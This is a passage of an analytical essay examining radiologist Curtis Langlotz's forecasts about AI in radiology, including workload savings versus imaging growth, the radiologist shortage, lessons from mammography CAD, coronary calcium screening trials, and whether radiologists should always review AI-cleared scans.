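The broadest evidence comes from the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census of UK departments. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*, 75% of departments use AI, but it isn't reducing radiologists' workload overall. Only 11% use it to draft reports. Of those, 24% say it reduces their workload, the highest share for any use in radiology. That ranking fits Langlotz's preference for drafting, but about three-quarters of the departments with drafting tools don't report less work. Choosing and monitoring the software takes staff time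 that departments don't have.

Vendors are more optimistic. Jeff Chang of Rad AI told Imaging Technology News that the company's software for writing a report's conclusions saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift. He said saving an hour a day could improve productivity by up to 25% or more, but a radiologist who finishes nine hours of work in eight can do 12.5% more in a full shift.

### Can a job be split into tasks?

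In *Reconfiguring work*, Aristidou (2026), a management researcher at University College London, objects to the whole method. Aristidou argues that the tasks in a job are connected, so giving one to a machine changes the others. For instance, when AI outlines the organs near a tumour, people have to decide who checks the outline and who is responsible for mistakes. That extra work can cancel the time saved. Trainees also learn from routine work, so a department may want people to keep doing some of it.

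This is a fair criticism of the 33% estimate, and the UK census fits it well. Langlotz leaves out the time that radiologists will spend overseeing AI, and he told Imaging Technology News that radiologists have become "the primary mode of integrating all of those things" on their desktops. But Aristidou has no alternative estimate. Aristidou also thinks AI may help shift work to technologists and other doctors, an effect missing from the 33% that would further reduce the need for radiologists.

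### Will more scans use up the time saved?

Langlotz concludes that growth in imaging will probably more than offset the 33% time savings, so the need for radiologists will keep rising, but more slowly. The paper doesn't model that growth, and the arithmetic below isn't Langlotz's.

After a 33% cut, the same scans take 67% of today's hours. For hours to return to today's level, the workload would have to grow by 49% in five years (1 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.49), or about 8.3% a year.

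| Hours saved by AI | Change in total hours if imaging grows 4% a year | Change if imaging doubles in ten years | Growth needed to keep hours level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% (low estimate) | +5% | +22% | 3.1% a year |
| 23% (base case without study delegation) | −6% | +9% | 5.4% a year |
| 33% (base case) | −18% | −5% | 8.3% a year |
| 49% (high estimate) | −38% | −28% | 14.4% a year |

As evidence of growth, Langlotz cites a near doubling of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, over the past decade. Even if all imaging grew that fast, volume would rise 41% in five years, and radiologists' hours in the base case would still be 5% below today's. So the base case and the growth figure together don't support the conclusion.

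The doubling is doubtful. Langlotz cites a study of hospital inpatients, and AuntMinnie's *Is more reliance on advanced imaging leading to higher workloads?* describes what appears to be the same one. Adjusted for the mix of patients, CT exams rose by 19.2% and MRI exams by 21.4% between 2012 and 2023. Work units nearly doubled, rising by 80.6% for CT and 90.7% for MRI. They may be a better guide to radiologists' hours if scans have become more complicated, but even they grew by only about 6% a year. The total number of exams, adjusted the same way, fell because doctors ordered fewer X-rays, ultrasounds and nuclear medicine scans, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists’ inpatient workload increases significantly despite dip in disease severity*.

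Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* reports on a larger study of 46 million exams at about 170 US sites, where volume has grown roughly 31% since 2018, or almost 5% a year. At that pace, radiologists' hours would be about 15% lower after five years in the base case. If radiologists keep reading every scan, though, the growth would nearly cancel out the time saved.

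Forecasts of future growth are much lower. Langlotz calls the number of radiologists relatively static and cites *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055*, which gives 37,482 radiologists in 2023 and projects 25.7% more by 2055 if training places don't increase. A companion study on demand in the same journal forecasts that imaging will grow by 17% to 27% over 30 years, depending on the type of scan, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction*. That is less than 1% a year, so recent growth would have to slow sharply for the forecast to come true.

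The Harvard economist David Cutler argued in April 2026 that a slowdown in imaging had helped the US avoid a shortage of radiologists. His evidence includes a study in which imaging use levelled off or fell between 2010 and 2016. Radiology Business' *Harvard economist claims imaging volumes are falling, blunting need for more radiologists* lists several newer studies that show growth, and these are a better guide to the present. Still, the earlier lull, like the history of bank tellers, is a reason not to count on decades of growth.

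On the other hand, AI could itself increase demand by making scans faster and cheaper. Langlotz compares AI to the switch from film to digital images, which made radiologists more productive without displacing them. At Vancouver General Hospital, productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT within a year of the switch, according to Works in Progress, and no radiologists lost their jobs. Imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. But that is about 6% a year, which is still less than 8.3% even after adding population growth.

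### The shortage

Langlotz has better replies than workload growth. The paper describes its estimates as probably the upper end, because hospitals will adopt the tools in stages, few will buy all of them, and many people may resist delegation to AI. If the real saving is nearer 14%, workload growth of just over 3% a year is enough to offset it.

The other reply is that the US already has too few radiologists. Their number rose by 12% between 2010 and 2022, from 34,328 to 38,306, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. Relative to the population, it rose only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. *AI solutions to the radiology workforce shortage* (2025) reports 1,930 vacancies on the American College of Radiology's job board, while fewer than 1,400 doctors a year start training in the specialty. In a 2023 survey, 69% of radiologists called their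 organisation understaffed, according to Radiology Business' *‘Understaffing is ubiquitous’ in radiology, according to new ACR/RBMA workforce survey*.

Patients are waiting longer as a result. Hall (2026), in *Rising Imaging Volume in Radiology*, cites a 110% increase over ten years in the time it takes to get a report, with most of the increase in 2022 and 2023. David Larson, a Stanford radiologist, told Hall that it is "crushing" to finish a day's work with a list as long as it was that morning.

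The shortage is worse in some places than others. In the study of 170 sites, the number of working radiologists grew by nearly 24%, and the average radiologist read 49.4 exams a day, almost the same as in 2018. In the busiest quarter, the figure rose from 56.6 to 73.9. Radiologists are also leaving the profession faster, at an annual rate of 2.5% in 2022, up from 1.1% in 2014, according to the American College of Radiology. The College also cites a federal forecast that the US will have 90% of the radiologists it needs in 2038, and expects the shortage to stay about the same until then.

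If the US has 90% of the radiologists it needs today, the work already requires 11% more hours than they can supply. With Langlotz's full 33% saving and growth of 4% a year, the hours needed in five years would be about 9% below what today's radiologists supply. With the 23% saving, they would be about 4% above that supply. Langlotz is probably right that few radiologists will lose their jobs to AI by 2030, but that depends more on the existing shortage and slow adoption than on growth in imaging.

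## When does Langlotz think AI can be trusted with patients?

Langlotz's warning about trusting AI too early comes from mammography. In the 2000s, American radiologists rushed to buy computer-aided detection (CAD), which marked suspicious spots on mammograms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it in 1998, but in 2001 radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, began paying more for mammograms read with CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. CAD cost the country more than $400 million a year.

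### The software that didn't help

In the 2019 editorial, Langlotz calls CAD "a cautionary tale" and cites a large study that found no benefit. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms taken from 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009. The mammograms were read by 271 radiologists at 66 US facilities, who used CAD for about four-fifths of them. The researchers used cancer registries to identify women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

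| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists caught (sensitivity) | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared (specificity) | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity among the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD changed nothing, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. The last row is more worrying because the same radiologists caught fewer cancers when they had the software. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that finding, which comes from a subgroup in an observational study.

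Langlotz suggests that false alarms wore radiologists down. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would help find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while putting 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. A radiologist who has to dismiss two to four false marks per patient could easily dismiss the real one too.

That could explain why CAD didn't help, but it doesn't explain why radiologists might do worse with it. Lehman and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which radiologists more often passed over a visible lesion if the software hadn't marked it. So radiologists may have ignored most of the marks and still felt reassured when there weren't any.

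The early studies hadn't shown any of this because they mostly tested whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms. It could, but those results were a poor guide to how radiologists would use it in a busy clinic. Newer software has done much better in the MASAI trial, where radiologists using AI caught more cancers without more false alarms. CAD's record is therefore a reason to ask for trials like MASAI before paying for today's mammography AI, rather than to reject it.

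### Why clearance isn't enough

Langlotz drew a second lesson from CAD. In 2019 he wrote that the newer AI tools had won regulatory clearance based on their performance at a few health care organisations, and that it was still unclear whether they would generalize to the full variety of radiology practices.

A model can be less useful in a new hospital even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose it catches 90% of cases of a disease and correctly clears 90% of healthy patients. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, about 69% of its alarms are real. In a screening programme where 1% have it, only about 8% are real, and the radiologist is again dismissing mostly false marks. Accuracy can also fall if the new hospital has different scanners or younger patients, though the drop isn't always large. DAMO RADAR, the abdominal CT model, did only slightly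 worse at eight outside centres than in internal testing.

The number of FDA-authorised AI devices has grown quickly. *AI in radiology and interventions* counts 1,247 by August 2025, and Knowable Magazine gives 1,400 by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. *AI in radiology and interventions* also describes strong results in controlled tests but uneven evidence from everyday practice, roughly the same gap Langlotz described in 2019.

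### Six ingredients for better AI

Langlotz set out what he wants done about it in the President's Address at RSNA 2024. He began with a woman who fell off her bicycle in 2015 and had a chest CT. The detection software of the time flagged four possible lung nodules, and the radiologist thought one was worth following up. Nobody noticed her broken ribs, which were visible on the scan in retrospect. Six months later, another clinic recommended a biopsy of the nodule because it didn't have her old images. She went back to the first hospital, paid $10 for a CD of the images and took it to the clinic. The images showed that the nodule hadn't changed, so the clinic cancelled the biopsy.

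Radiology Business' *RSNA president offers 6 ingredients for a 'better AI future'* gives the full list of what Langlotz asked for:

1. Hospitals should send images to each other over the internet, as many already do with medical records, so that patients don't have to carry CDs.
2. Patients should have an easy way to donate their de-identified data to research, much as people sign up to donate organs. A diverse team should guide the collection of training data from the first day, so that the model works for everyone.
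3. Researchers should learn more about how machines can make people perform worse. One example is automation bias, the tendency to believe a machine too readily. Langlotz wants models to explain their reasoning and show how confident they are.
4. Regulators should put less emphasis on clearance before sale and more on what happens afterwards. Langlotz compared the 50-year-old US framework to racing a 2024 car on the chassis of a 1976 Oldsmobile.
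5. Developers should publish model cards, which are like nutrition labels for AI. A card could warn a children's hospital that a model had learned only from adults. Langlotz also wants a version of Consumer Reports, the American product-testing magazine, to compare AI products independently.
6. Developers should run prospective clinical trials of AI for high-stakes uses, and hospitals should keep checking its accuracy after they install it. A new scanner, a clinic with different patients or a new strain of pneumonia could all make it less accurate.

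The last three most directly address what went wrong with CAD. The study Langlotz cites came out 13 years after Medicare raised its payments, and routine monitoring might have raised doubts much sooner.

The bicycle story is less persuasive. In Langlotz's improved version, newer software finds both rib fractures and raises no false alarms about nodules. Yet in July 2026 he still complained that radiologists have to sort true detections from false ones. And the unnecessary biopsy recommendation had nothing to do with AI, since the clinic only needed the old images.

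Langlotz also supports training for radiologists, though it isn't on the list. In an interview after RSNA 2023, he told Book (2024) that the society's AI certificates teach radiologists when to adopt a tool and how to work with it. Over a quarter of the doctors in a 2026 American Medical Association survey had received no training about AI, and only 11% had received a lot, according to Knowable Magazine.

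Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told the magazine that such training should teach radiologists, for example, if a tool will be wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. She also suggests tracking how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. Someone who accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate probably isn't checking them properly.

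### The 2023 predictions

Some of these requests began as predictions. *The RSNA article's comments on the future of AI in radiology*, an interview with the head of the software company Celsus AI, lists the headings of Langlotz's ten forecasts from 2023. In three of them, he predicted that online image exchange would save more than $200 million a year, that reformed regulations would speed up improvements in care, and that a widely available imaging database, measured in petabytes (millions of gigabytes), would "unleash unbiased AI".

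None of the three had happened by the time of the address, when Langlotz was still asking hospitals to give up CDs and regulators to modernise. According to AuntMinnie's *RSNA President* (2024), he also described a "massive medical data gap", with non-medical training datasets more than 100 times larger than medical ones. He repeated the figure in November 2025.

The forecast that language models would help patients understand their reports has fared better. Langlotz told Stanford University that his group had built RadGPT, which links difficult terms in a report to a chatbot that explains them, and would soon release it to the public. He called it safe and not prone to hallucinations but gave no error rate, which a hospital should want to see by his own standards.

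### Persuasive but wrong

In the PMWC interview, Langlotz separates trust from trustworthiness. AI can be "persuasive but wrong", so a doctor may trust a system that doesn't deserve it. He names four ways to make a system trustworthy:

- randomised trials in which patients do better because of it
- rigorous checks that it works in each new setting
- accurate explanations of its conclusions
- well-calibrated confidence, meaning that when it gives a diagnosis an 80% chance, it is right about 80% of the time

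The first two are the strongest because they measure what happens to patients and catch failures whatever the cause. An explanation can be persuasive but wrong, and a radiologist may have no way to tell. Calibrated confidence helps only if radiologists weigh it correctly, which they failed to do in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

### Waiting for a "ChatGPT moment"

Langlotz expects large gains from training on far more medical data. He told Book that developers can hide part of an image and have the model predict what is missing, or pair an image with a report and have the model judge whether they match. Neither method requires a doctor to label the images first, so a model can learn from a hospital's whole archive.

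In early 2024 Langlotz told both Book and Thomas that medicine hadn't yet had its "ChatGPT moment". By that December, AuntMinnie reported, he thought radiology was close to one and said that even a single institution's data could do much to close the gap. In November 2025 he hoped that a model trained on Stanford's radiology archive, by then 1.8 petabytes, would surprise people as ChatGPT had.

Several models in 2026 moved in that direction. DAMO RADAR learned from existing hospital reports, much as Langlotz had described, and Stanford's Merlin is similarly broad. But Langlotz had defined the moment as unexpected performance "right out of the box", and general-purpose models probably came closest to that. The best one nearly matched radiologists' accuracy on Radiology's Last Exam, though it wasn't designed for radiology.

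Many of those models are still too confident in their wrong answers to meet Langlotz's fourth condition, and a test on selected cases can't meet his first.

### The coronary calcium trial

Langlotz's favourite example of AI that has earned trust is an opportunistic screening tool that looks for calcium in the heart's arteries on ordinary chest CTs. Calcium is a sign of plaque, which raises the risk of a heart attack, and cholesterol-lowering drugs such as statins reduce that risk. The Boston cardiologist Ron Blankstein says in Hall's *SCCT* (2026) that radiologists often ignore the calcium or bury it in the report.

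Researchers in the Stanford trial ran the algorithm on chest CTs from 2014 to 2019. They included only patients with no known cardiovascular disease from plaque and no previous statin prescription. The algorithm found calcium in 424 of 2,113 such patients. After further exclusions, the researchers randomly assigned 194 patients either to usual care or to a group in which they told both the patient and the family doctor about the calcium. The results cover the 173 patients whose calcium a radiologist confirmed.

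Within six months, 44 of the 86 patients in the notified group had a statin prescription (51.2%), compared with 6 of the 87 in usual care (6.9%). More patients in the notified group were also tested for heart disease (15.1% compared with 2.3%).

The algorithm had found calcium in both groups, although Langlotz described the second group to Stanford University as one "that didn't use the algorithm". The groups differed in whether anyone passed on the finding. The trial is therefore good evidence that telling people works. AI helped by finding these people in old scans that nobody was going to reread.

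A larger trial had similar results. In the *AI INFORM Trial*, Huck, Blair and colleagues (2026) randomised 660 patients with calcium on a chest CT at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Doctors received an alert and an email for half of the patients. After a year, 62.7% of the notified group had started or stepped up cholesterol treatment, compared with 19.1% of the others. LDL ("bad") cholesterol fell by an average of 17 mg/dL in the notified group and 4 mg/dL in the other, and heart testing didn't increase. Nanox.AI, which makes the software, helped fund the study.

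Langlotz says the Stanford algorithm could save "tens or hundreds of thousands of lives". Statins prevent heart attacks, so the algorithm could plausibly save some lives, but neither trial supports an estimate of how many. The Stanford trial's main outcome was prescriptions. In the Boston trial, nine patients died in the notified group and two in the other group. That difference may well be chance, because there were so few deaths and so many outcomes were compared, but it isn't evidence of lives saved.

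The CorCal trial, which the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported in August, adds some doubt about using coronary calcium to choose who gets statins. It compared that approach with using the usual risk factors in 5,772 patients. After 4.2 years, 2.7% of each group had died or had a heart attack, a stroke or a procedure to reopen an artery, but there were too few of these events to rule out a difference. The trial also didn't test AI or include a group that received no advice, so it doesn't refute Langlotz. American guidelines have meanwhile moved closer to his view. According to *Age-Dependent Efficacy of Incidental Coronary Artery Calcium on Pre-CAG Chest CT*, the 2026 cholesterol guideline recommends that doctors take calcium on ordinary chest CTs into account.

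In the Stanford trial, a radiologist checked the algorithm's findings and didn't confirm calcium in 21 of the 194 patients, or about one in nine. Blankstein, who worked on the Boston trial, told Hall that someone still has to check what the algorithm marks, even though it agreed with radiologists more than 90% of the time in a separate study of 5,468 scans.

### Should a radiologist always be in the loop?

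Imaging Technology News paraphrased Langlotz as saying in July 2026 that radiologists should always stay in the loop, though he may have put it less absolutely. But seven months earlier, in the workforce paper, he had expected nearly a third of the time saved by AI to come from study delegation, which he described as "placing radiologists out of the loop".

The conflict dates back to at least 2023, when one of the predictions was that highly sensitive AI would reduce the need for people to interpret images. *Two radiology luminaries opine on the future of AI and imaging informatics*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, says Langlotz accepted that AI might someday replace human review of screening mammograms, but still thought radiologists would be essential for editing and finalising reports.

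Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that radiologists are still needed because they and AI make different mistakes. If AI finds 95% of lung nodules and radiologists find 90%, radiologists will still find some of the 5% that the AI missed. Together they would find 99.5% if their mistakes were unrelated. In practice the figure would be lower because some nodules are hard for both, and the radiologist has to look as carefully as if the AI weren't there.

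When AI is nearly always right, radiologists can gradually stop watching for its rare errors, a problem Knowable Magazine calls automation complacency. It would be worst on the scans that AI rates as almost certainly normal, which are the ones delegated to AI in Langlotz's model.

Celsus AI says its software cleared more than 40,000 screening chest X-rays as normal and made about 15 to 20 mistakes, or one in roughly 2,000 to 2,700 cleared X-rays. At 13 seconds each, the average for AI-normal X-rays in an earlier study, a radiologist would spend seven to ten hours rereading them for each mistake, and might still miss it. These are a vendor's numbers from one screening service, so other hospitals could do worse. Radiologists also make mistakes, and those in Lehman's study missed about one cancer in eight without CAD.

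In the workforce paper, Langlotz writes that letting AI clear some scans while radiologists read the rest can be at least as accurate as having radiologists read them all, though he says more evidence is needed. Current guidance leans against such delegation, since *AI in radiology and interventions* says regulatory frameworks and professional advice stress human oversight and continued monitoring.

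Langlotz's two positions are easiest to reconcile if we read the paper as a forecast and the interview as advice. He can expect hospitals to delegate normal scans and still think they shouldn't. But then he can't count the time saved by delegation as part of how AI should help with the shortage.

He could also mean a looser kind of loop, in which radiologists decide how certain the AI must be to clear a scan, then audit a sample of its decisions. That would fit the monitoring he called for at RSNA 2024, but it would stretch the usual meaning of the phrase, because nobody would review most of the cleared scans before patients got their results.

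In the PMWC interview, Langlotz accepts that AI alone has outperformed a doctor using AI in some recent studies, and he blames poor collaboration between the two. That makes "always" harder to defend. Radiologists should stay if better collaboration can fix the problem, but if it can't, requiring them to read every scan could leave some patients worse off.

Applying Langlotz's first condition for trustworthiness would be a good way to find out whether AI can safely clear normal-looking scans. In a randomised trial, AI could clear these scans in one group while radiologists read every scan in the other, and researchers could then count the cancers that turn up later in each.
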